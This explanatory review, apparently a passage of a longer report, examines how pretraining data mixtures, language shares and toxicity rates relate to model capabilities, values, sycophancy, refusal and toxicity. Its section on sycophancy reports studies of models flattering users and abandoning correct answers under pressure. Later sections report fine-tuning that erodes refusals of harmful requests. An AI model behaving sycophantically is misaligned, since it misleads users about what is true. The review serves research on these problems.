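Mixtures also change over time, as do other parts of model development. Liu and colleagues warn that popular architectures and data compositions probably differ between periods. They noticed, for example, that recent models trained on synthetic text, such as Phi and SmolLM, produce more question words. In a regression, the effects of other changes, such as better filters, could then look like effects of the mixture. Controlling for developer and year would help only if individual developers had released models with different mixtures at about the same time, and few have.

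Even a perfect estimate of the effect of web text would be an average over very different pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained on selections from large pools of web pages. All the training data was web text, but models trained on pages similar to the test questions needed only about half the computing to match the accuracy of models trained on a strong existing selection, and about a fifth to match models trained on unfiltered pages. Source labels can also overlap. For example, C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl. The method in *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates a model's hidden data mixture from its output, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 42% when it treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources.

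### Predicting loss from small runs

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by setting the shares themselves. A data mixing law is a formula, fitted to such experiments, that predicts the loss from the mixture. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this one for the loss on text from source i:

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

Here r_1 to r_M are the mixture shares. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i sets the scale of the rest. Each t_ij describes how text from source j affects the loss on source i, and a negative value means it lowers that loss. In a test with five broad groups of sources, most groups barely affected one another, but dialogue lowered the loss on web text, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

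Suppose a developer trains three small models on different mixtures of code and web text. With two sources, one share determines the other, so the formula reduces to c + k × exp(t r), where r is the share of code. The losses in this example are invented.

| Code share | Loss on code | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (trained) | 2.000 | 3.00 |
| 30% (trained) | 1.500 | 3.05 |
| 50% (trained) | 1.250 | 3.15 |
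| 70% (predicted) | 1.125 | 3.35 |

The loss on code drops by 0.5 and then by 0.25, so the drop halves with each step of 20 percentage points. If that continued, the loss would approach 1.0, which is c. The halving also gives a t of ln(0.5) / 0.2, or −3.47, and a k of 1.41. The loss on web text rises by 0.05 and then by 0.10, so the rise doubles with each step, which gives a c of 2.95, a t of +3.47 and a k of 0.035. If both losses count equally, the best mixture has 53% code. If web text counts nine times as much, the best mixture has 22% code.

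Real losses are noisy, so researchers train more models than the formula has unknowns. Ye and colleagues fitted their law to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text, then used it to predict the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.007 on books, 0.008 on web text and 0.037 on code. Guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.88, respectively.

To predict a large model's loss, the researchers trained small models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens each. For every mixture, they extrapolated the loss to 100 billion training tokens, then to a billion parameters. They fitted the mixing law to these extrapolated losses and chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. A billion-parameter model trained on that mixture matched the final loss of one trained on the corpus's default mixture in 73% of the steps.

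Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into one formula:

L = E + 1 / (C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A / N^α + B / D^β

In the formula, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and h_1 to h_k are the sources' shares of the data. The other values are determined by experiment. The formula was fitted to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested on models of 3 and 7 billion. The average error ranged from 0.3% of the loss on C4 to 4.5% on Wikipedia. Ten to twenty mixtures were enough for a good fit.

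Researchers still disagree about the right formula. *RegMix* (2024) found that, for most sources, loss did not follow a simple curve as the source's own share changed, because the sources interact. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traced the inconsistent results of earlier mixing methods to inaccurate parameters in the laws those methods imply. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), mixtures chosen with a newer formula had lower loss than those chosen with either the exponential law or the formula of Shukor and colleagues. The newer formula assumes that sources share basic skills but compete for a model's limited capacity.

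Small runs can also mislead when a source is scarce. If a source of 5 billion tokens makes up 1% of the mixture, a run of 30 billion tokens uses only 0.3 billion of them. A run of 6 trillion tokens would need 60 billion, so the model would train on the source twelve times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that mixture experiments fail to carry over to larger scales because of such differences in repetition. Shukor and colleagues' law assumes no repetition.

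### From loss to values

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict its values, because loss is an average over all tokens and a value may affect very few of them. Suppose a model's political stance matters for one token in 10,000. Changing the loss on each of those tokens by 1.0, a large change, would move the average loss by only 0.0001. Ye and colleagues' law had an error of about 0.007 even on the source it predicted best, so it could predict the loss very well and still give no information about the stance.

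Loss is an imperfect guide even to capabilities. Shukor and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on several mixtures. The mixture chosen for the lowest average loss across all sources scored 32% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A mixture chosen for low loss on a set of instruction examples scored 37%. The corpus's standard mixture scored 25%, no better than guessing, but did best on ARC Challenge.

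A developer could instead measure a value in each small model and fit a curve to the results. This would take little compute, but models of 70 million parameters rarely answer questions about values coherently, and the curve might not hold in larger models or after post-training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that narrow or biased mixtures may make later safety training harder. That is plausible, but the studies it surveys commonly use loss to measure performance, and loss can't show whether safety training becomes harder.

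### Sycophancy, refusal and personality

Few studies from 2026 relate the share of each source in a corpus to a model's dispositions. Most compare training stages or add documents written for a purpose. In the closest controlled experiments, researchers compared stereotypes across 25 data recipes or removed whole sources from a corpus.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, has received the most attention. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each training stage of three open models. The base models came from different developers and corpora, but they scored 71.4%, 71.6% and 72.1% on a test of whether a model echoes the user's stated opinion. After supervised fine-tuning they scored 91.8%, 79.6% and 84.8%. The base models differed more when a user disputed a correct answer, giving in between 59% and 78% of the time. The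 corpora might explain that spread, but the models also differ in size and training method, and the corpus of one is not public.

The presence of instruction-style text in a corpus is by itself a poor predictor of sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's own answer, then measured how much more often the model dropped it after the user stated the opposite opinion than after a neutral remark. In Olmo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced text formatted as instructions. The new mixture may explain that rise, but the pretraining text of another model, Apertus, also included instruction-style sources, and its difference stayed between 8 and 26 points until supervised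 fine-tuning.

A prediction of average sycophancy would also not show which questions make a model give in to pressure, which a safety tester wants to know. Huang and Cai compared six released models with the base models they came from. After they accounted for answers given without pressure, a base model's behaviour explained at most 15% of the remaining variation in which questions made the released model give in. Models that shared a base but had different post-training gave in on different questions.

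Refusal rates differ widely between base models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests this is because developers now filter pretraining text for safety or add examples of safe behaviour. A few such examples could change how often a model refuses without noticeably changing any source's share of the corpus.

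Targeted documents can have lasting effects. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models trained from the start of pretraining on text about a desired persona still scored higher on two tests of values after post-training, whether safety examples made up 0% or 60% of the post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also varied targeted documents, which made up only 1 to 2% of the midtraining data.

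*Experiences Build Characters* (2026) uses the style of each source as a proxy for personality traits. For example, it treats a high rate of commands as a sign of extraversion, on the hypothesis that a model trained on commands will sound assertive. In Liu and colleagues' data, however, the correlation between the frequency of imperative verbs in a corpus and in a model's unprompted writing was only 0.44. This is reason for doubt, because even a simple habit of style carried over only loosely.

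## What does the share of each language predict?

A language's share of training tokens helps predict how well a model handles that language, but the evidence that it predicts the values a model expresses is much weaker. Most studies of values test models whose language shares are undisclosed, and many treat the language of a question as a stand-in for both the training text and a national culture.

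### Share, prompt language and culture

If 1% of a corpus is Danish, Danish has a training share of 1%. When a user writes to the model in Danish, the prompt language is Danish. Whether the reply resembles what people in Denmark think is a question about culture.

A larger share of Danish text gives the model more examples of Danish opinion, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model learns from them. A prompt's language is always a clue to its source. As with the newsletters in the nurse example, the best prediction within Danish text therefore depends on what Danish writers say, whatever else the corpus contains. The share should matter most when the corpus has so little text in a language that the model has to rely on what it learned from other languages.

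Even if two languages have equal shares of the corpus, a model can answer differently in each, because each is associated with different writers and perhaps with different habits from post-training. Naming a country in the prompt can have a separate effect. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied language and country independently in three models and scored the answers from individualist to collectivist. Naming a country in an English prompt made all three models' answers more collectivist, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. When the prompt already named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's answers even more collectivist but Gemini's less collectivist. The developers do not publish their language shares, but shares alone are unlikely to explain why the same switch had opposite effects.

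The language of a training document is also only a loose guide to the country it describes. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the places described in samples from CulturaX, an open corpus of multilingual web text, in *The Culture Funnel*. The table shows the two most common countries for each of five languages, with each country's percentage of the documents that have cultural content and an identifiable place.

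| Language of the text | Most common country | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74% | Portugal, 11% |
| German | Germany, 63% | Austria, 9% |
| Spanish | Spain, 32% | Mexico, 13% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 19% | Saudi Arabia, 11% |
| English | United States, 18% | India, 8% |

Portuguese text with cultural content is mostly about Brazil, while a corpus's share of English text indicates little about any one country. The country labels describe what a text is about, and its author may live elsewhere.

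### Transfer and interference between languages

The firmest evidence on language shares comes from controlled retraining, and all of it concerns capability, measured as loss on unseen text. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models, of up to 45 million parameters, on over 250 languages. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages improved performance on languages with little text of their own, as much as increasing that text by up to 33% would have. Performance on languages with plenty of text got worse, and with larger datasets the added text hurt performance on both groups.

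Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments for *ATLAS*, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much one language helps another, they recorded the loss a model reached after training on d = 42 billion tokens of a single language. They then trained a model on equal parts of that language and a second one, and counted the tokens, b, it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is (2d − b) / d. If a model trained on Portuguese and Spanish needed 84 billion tokens to match one trained only on Portuguese, it would have used the same amount of Portuguese, so the Spanish text would have made no difference and the score would be 0. If it needed only 63 billion, the score would be 0.5.

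Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training signals. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so in an even split the second language usually hindered learning of the first. Help was also often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A (r = −0.11).

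They also fitted a formula for the loss on each language when a model learns K languages in equal amounts:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

N is again the number of parameters, but D is now the number of tokens per language, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large both become. The positive exponent means that each added language leaves less of the model's capacity for the others. The negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less text of its own as others are added. According to the formula, covering four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Each language's share then falls to a quarter of what it was, although the loss on it has not risen. So even for capability, a share means little without the total number of tokens and the size of the model.

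### Do answers match a country's values?

Researchers usually compare the values a model expresses with answers to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in nearly 100 countries largely the same questions about family, religion, politics and morals since 1981. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing what language share predicts. They asked two OpenAI models 94 of the survey's questions for 21 pairs of country and language. The proportion of the world's websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy and 72% in GPT-4-turbo's.

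OpenAI does not publish each language's share of its training data, so the website figures are a guess at those shares. The prompts also told the model to answer as a citizen of the country, which tests its knowledge of what people there think rather than what it says by default. The scoring is crude too, because an answer counted as wrong if it missed the survey average by at least half of that average, so a 6 was an error where the average was 4 but not where it was 8. Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate.

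In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) measured models' default answers with questions that never named a country. They asked six models, in four languages, to imagine the replies of ten survey respondents, then compared the fraction in favour of each view with real survey results. They used Danish and Dutch as test cases because each is used mainly in one country. Answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if pretraining text determined the values, despite the language's small share, and American opinion if post-training in English did. The results were mixed. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local opinion in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues assumed each language's share of the training data without knowing it.

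Another approach compares models from developers in different countries, assuming that Chinese companies train on more Chinese text. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, on a scale from −1 to 1, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity also narrowed the gap only slightly. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, two of them from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that most came closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. Neither study had access to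 the share of each language in the models' training data.

Models built for one country do not reliably reflect its values or know its culture better than other models do. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that six models for Indian languages matched Indian values no better than global models did. It attributes this to the Western bias of web-scale pretraining, which is plausible, but a survey of models' answers cannot establish the cause. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models in the languages of six countries and found that some domestic models were much less accurate about their own country's culture than foreign models were.

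Some results do suggest that the training text plays a role. According to *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) found that a model's match with a culture depended on both the prompt language and the language mix of its pretraining. But models with different mixes usually differ in other ways too. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) offers a rare comparison of models whose training source is known and shared. It tested mBERT and XLM, two early models with the same architecture, both trained on Wikipedia and neither post-trained as an assistant. The values measured in one correlated only weakly with those in the other, and neither model's answers correlated significantly with the World Values Survey.

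### The same question in several languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the same model's passages for and against. The prompt language, mostly in combination with the topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this position, and the choice of model for 12%. But systematic variation was only 12% of all variation, and most of the rest came from how the prompts were worded.

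The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well (r = 0.61). Models that learn from much the same web text in each language would produce such a pattern, but the training data were inaccessible. The translated phrases might also produce it, since every model received the same ones. The pattern did not match the World Values Survey better than chance. A simple effect of language share might make a language lean the same way on every topic, but no language did.

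Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found far smaller differences. They asked models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. In the six models that gave stable answers, overall stances in the other four languages did not differ significantly from those in English, though support for environmental protection was higher in German, Spanish and Italian. Five closely related languages probably differ less than 16 languages from nine families. The studies also used different measures. If a model's supporting, opposing and neutral passages all lean left, its neutral point stays in the middle, so the method in *Clash of Languages* may understate differences between models.

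Measured differences between languages also depend on the questionnaire. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, which places answers on an economic and a social axis. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five reversed their ranking when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English. The differences between languages persisted with new translations, but their size, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording and the questionnaire. A correlation between these differences and each language's share of the corpus could therefore partly reflect the translations.

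Researchers disagree about whether the prompt language makes a model express the opinions of that language's speakers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concludes that the prompt language can steer a model strongly towards a country's views. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used nine languages to test the narrower question of whether models absorb people's experience of their own institutions. If they do, their moral ratings should differ more between languages when institutions matter to the case. The ratings differed no more on 15 such cases than on nine control cases.

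### Post-training, kinds of text and who writes

Post-training is the strongest rival explanation for these results. Weeber and colleagues trained two models on English preference data to make them more left-wing or more right-wing, and the models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages, even though the pretraining shares had not changed. Haslett and colleagues' results also point to post-training. When they left out the questions about care for others, the American tilt on one of their surveys shrank by about a third, and avoiding harm is a standard goal of post-training. The effect differs between models, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that Llama had moved towards respecting a user's own preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral had moved towards following cultural norms.

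Post-training data also contain less about culture than pretraining data. Sahu and colleagues labelled 65% of their CulturaX sample as cultural, compared with 12% of a set of instruction examples and under 1% of a set of reasoning examples. These figures are rough, because human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural and the CulturaX sample over-represents small languages by design.

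The kind of text matters too. A corpus can gain Chinese tokens from translated American websites or the output of American chatbots, and neither adds much Chinese opinion. Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on text from OpenAI's models. Developers can also remove opinions without changing a language's share much. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers removed text with specifically American views from one model's data, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American values.

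Finally, people who write online are not a random sample of a country. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, and 30% of the younger half and 70% of the older half think divorce is wrong. Then half of all adults hold that view. If the younger half writes 80% of the web text on the subject, only 38% of the text expresses it. Doubling the language's share of the corpus would not change that percentage.

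### What a controlled test would hold fixed

A controlled test would train several models with, for example, 1%, 5% and 20% Danish text. It would keep the architecture, tokenizer, total number of tokens and post-training data the same, and also the mix of topics, formats and translated text within the Danish portion. More Danish means less of something else, so the test would need one set of models in which Danish replaces English and another in which it replaces a third language. It would also need to avoid repeating the Danish text more often at the higher shares. Researchers would then ask the base and post-trained models the same questions in Danish and English, using at least two independent translations, and compare the answers with those of Danes.

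Open multilingual corpora make such work possible. The corpus described in *Apertus* has 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and anyone can measure each language's share, subject to errors in language identification. The multilingual tests in *Apertus* and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) cover knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, but there seem to be no independent surveys of the models' values. Because the developers post-trained Apertus towards constitutional values, such a survey would have to include the base model.

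If the share itself shapes values, answers in both English and Danish should move towards Danish opinion as the Danish share grows. If the content of the Danish text shapes them instead, only the answers in Danish should move, and they should stop moving once the model has seen enough of that text. If post-training determines the assistants' values, the base models may differ, but the finished assistants should give much the same answers at every share.

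## What does the toxicity rate predict?

The toxicity rate of a corpus predicts how readily a base model writes toxic text. It predicts the toxicity of the post-trained model much less well, because some methods of reducing toxicity work better on models trained on more toxic text. In one experiment, adding toxic text to the corpus made the base model more toxic but the post-trained model less toxic.

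### Early evidence from base models

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured the toxicity of text that early models wrote without a prompt. It scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. GPT-1, whose corpus of books had a high toxicity rate, produced very toxic text in the fewest attempts. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had similar corpora, behaved similarly to each other.

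CTRL, another early model, wrote less toxic text than the others when it started from a control code for Wikipedia. CTRL's training corpus is the same whichever code it starts from, so this shows the influence of context, as with the newsletters in the nurse example. Context also narrowed the differences between models. When the models continued harmless half-sentences from the web, each model's chance of producing at least one toxic result in 25 attempts was between 44% and 60%, even for CTRL with the Wikipedia code.

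The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on selected web documents. The original model had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic snippet in 25 unprompted ones, so about 1.6% of single snippets were toxic (1 − 0.984^25 ≈ 0.33). Further training on non-toxic documents cut the 33% chance to 9% (about 0.4% of snippets), while further training on toxic documents raised it to 93% (about 10% of snippets).

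### What toxicity filters change

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of C4 and The Pile. To vary toxicity, they removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective API. They measured how often each model continued prompts with toxic text, and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table shows the C4 results as changes from the model trained on the full dataset.

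| Documents kept | Share of C4 | Toxic generation | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the least toxic | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Scores up to 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores up to 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores up to 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores up to 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity, which matters for content moderation. Most of the loss was on datasets of hate speech collected to fool classifiers. On the hardest of these, the strictest filter lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities and other groups, accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%.

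The word list originally used to filter C4 removed 21% of documents and reduced toxic generation by 26%, while the classifier achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14%. But the comparison favours the classifier, because Perspective API also scored the models' output. A model trained on text that Perspective API accepts will tend to write text that it accepts, including where the API misjudges a dialect or a mention of a minority.

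The strictest filter, which removed almost two fifths of the corpus, also lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. The smaller amount of text could explain the loss, although removing the least toxic 8% of documents also shrank the corpus and raised performance by 1.7%.

### Quality filters, sources and dates

Developers also filter for quality, often with a classifier that measures how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 27% of C4 with the lowest quality scores, toxic generation rose by 11.1%. Books may be part of the reason, since in The Pile they scored high on quality but contained the most profane, toxic and sexual text of any source.

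Books cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality 27% also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. The size of these effects is also uncertain, because Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once and give two slightly different sets of scores for unfiltered C4. The 11.1% rise would be about 6% if measured against the other set. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the 52% drop from the strictest toxicity filter.

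They also removed sources from The Pile one at a time. Toxic generation fell by 6.2% without books and by 5.2% without a collection of web pages linked on Reddit, although each made up only 7% of the corpus. It fell by 2.1% without Common Crawl, which made up 27%, and rose by 4.2% without Wikipedia. The directions of these changes are plausible, since books and web pages had the most toxic text, but each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be noise.

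The date of a corpus can also have lasting effects. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks using news, tweets and scientific papers from known years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test data, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test data. Models with 20 million parameters showed almost no decline, so experiments on very small models can miss effects that appear in larger ones.

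### Adding toxic text on purpose

Filtering toxic text out of a training corpus also makes the corpus smaller. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by keeping the amount of clean text constant and adding toxic text to it. The clean text was C4. The toxic text came from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and obscene posts, and made up 0% to 25% of the mixture in steps of five percentage points. For each mixture, they trained two one-billion-parameter models with different random seeds.

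They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on general instruction and preference datasets, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

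| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the base model 8 points more toxic, but after preference tuning, the model trained with it was 11 points less toxic than the clean one. Supervised fine-tuning lowered toxicity by 12 points in the model with 4chan text and by only 2 in the clean one, which left the two almost equally toxic. The reversal was larger on the prompts from Gehman and colleagues. There, the 4chan text raised the base model's score from 31.2 to 46.1 and lowered the score after preference tuning from 29.7 to 13.0. Predicting even which model was more toxic therefore requires knowing how the developer post-trained them,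 as well as the toxicity rates of the two corpora.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the loss of the model with 4chan text from 2.62 to 3.23, but the clean model's loss only from 2.60 to 2.88. At similar losses, the model with 4chan text was still less toxic. Its toxicity was 8.2 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88.

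### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If toxic text is rare in the corpus, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those for unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity will then disturb those concepts too. More toxic text could reduce this overlap.

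They illustrated this with a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. They measured each pattern's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other, max |v_i · v_j|, where each v is a pattern's direction, written as a unit vector. An entanglement of 0 means the pattern's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it is the same as another or exactly opposite to it. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or 0.43. Typical patterns had an entanglement of about 0.8. Rare patterns started higher and approached that level as their share of the training data grew.

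To look for the same effect in the larger models, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to separate toxic from harmless statements based on a model's activations. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The probes were more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The model with 4chan text also had more heads with very high probe accuracy, and these are the heads that steering adjusts.

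This supports the explanation only weakly. The average difference is small, and the heads all come from two models, so another pair could differ by more or less than the interval suggests. Recognition of toxicity also kept improving as the 4chan share grew, whereas the benefit for steering peaked at 10% and then shrank, so a clearer representation may help, but something else must limit the benefit.

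### The turn at about 10%

After preference tuning, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 with no 4chan data, 33.9 with a 5% share, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. The lowest score was at 15% here but at 10% on the other set of prompts. Two models per mixture are enough to show that scores stop falling and start rising somewhere in this region, but too few to locate the best share precisely. Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment for their own models.

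The best share of toxic text probably depends on the size of the corpus. The largest amount of 4chan text in the experiment was about 5.6 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining run of 5.9 trillion tokens would contain that much toxic text if 0.1% of its tokens were toxic. If a model needs a certain number of toxic examples to learn the concept of toxicity, rather than a certain share, large web corpora may supply enough even after filtering.

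4chan is also an extreme source, and it differs from C4 in more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and written in reply to other people, and some of the benefit could come from those features. Training another set of models on harmless forum posts would help separate the explanations. C4 is an unusual baseline too, because its word filter meant that the clean models saw less toxic language than models trained on ordinary web text would have.

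### Training only on safe text

Nobody seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment in much larger models. In related work, researchers have instead studied whether filtering the corpus makes models better at refusing harmful requests. Developers continue to filter. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content before pretraining, followed by separate post-training for safety.

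*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gave web pages a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

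| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of less safe pages | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The 5-point difference between the first two rows is modest evidence for this, since the strict selection also discarded much harmless information. The difference between the second and last rows is much larger, even though both corpora should have low toxicity rates because the added text was written to be safe. One model complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as the other. A low toxicity rate does not show whether the developer deleted the unsafe text or replaced it with something useful.

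*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies a similar approach to 4chan itself. It uses a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of posts from the politics board, aiming to remove the abuse and keep any facts about the world.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered a 600-billion-token run. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe, and the safest were those that received the added material starting 20% or 60% of the way through. Models that received the material earlier also saw more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate, although safety did not simply increase with quantity. The two projects share data, methods and several researchers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

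Sam and colleagues also used probes, and their results suggest that a clear internal representation matters most when the generation method uses it. Probes could most easily separate safe from unsafe text in models that received the added material from the start. Those models were the safest when a search procedure discarded continuations that the model associated with a warning tag for unsafe text, but not under ordinary sampling. In the 4chan experiment, too, the largest gains came from steering, which uses the model's representation of toxicity directly.

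### Toxicity and dangerous knowledge

Filters that remove knowledge can have a different effect from filters that remove toxicity. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a pretraining corpus as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without individual medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on the full corpus, with no notable increase in other refusals. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

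Rathi and Radford argue that token removal works because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Probes on the filtered models support this, since they could still separate medical from other text but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. Toxic text, however, mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so a model needs examples to recognise it.

Evidence about toxicity is not a reason to keep weapons instructions in a corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of terms to remove 8.42% of pretraining documents to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. According to Rathi and Radford, the filtered model was ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

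### The same rate in a different order

A corpus-wide toxicity rate also leaves out when in training the toxic text appears. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. A toxicity classifier would presumably flag some of this second kind of text.

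After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference tuning for general helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 in the copy with safety text. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Most of the protection disappeared when the safety text came before a batch of web text instead of after it, even though the corpus contained the same documents.

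These results cover three random seeds. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The protection shrank as the earlier training grew longer, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. A final batch of this size would therefore make almost no difference to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

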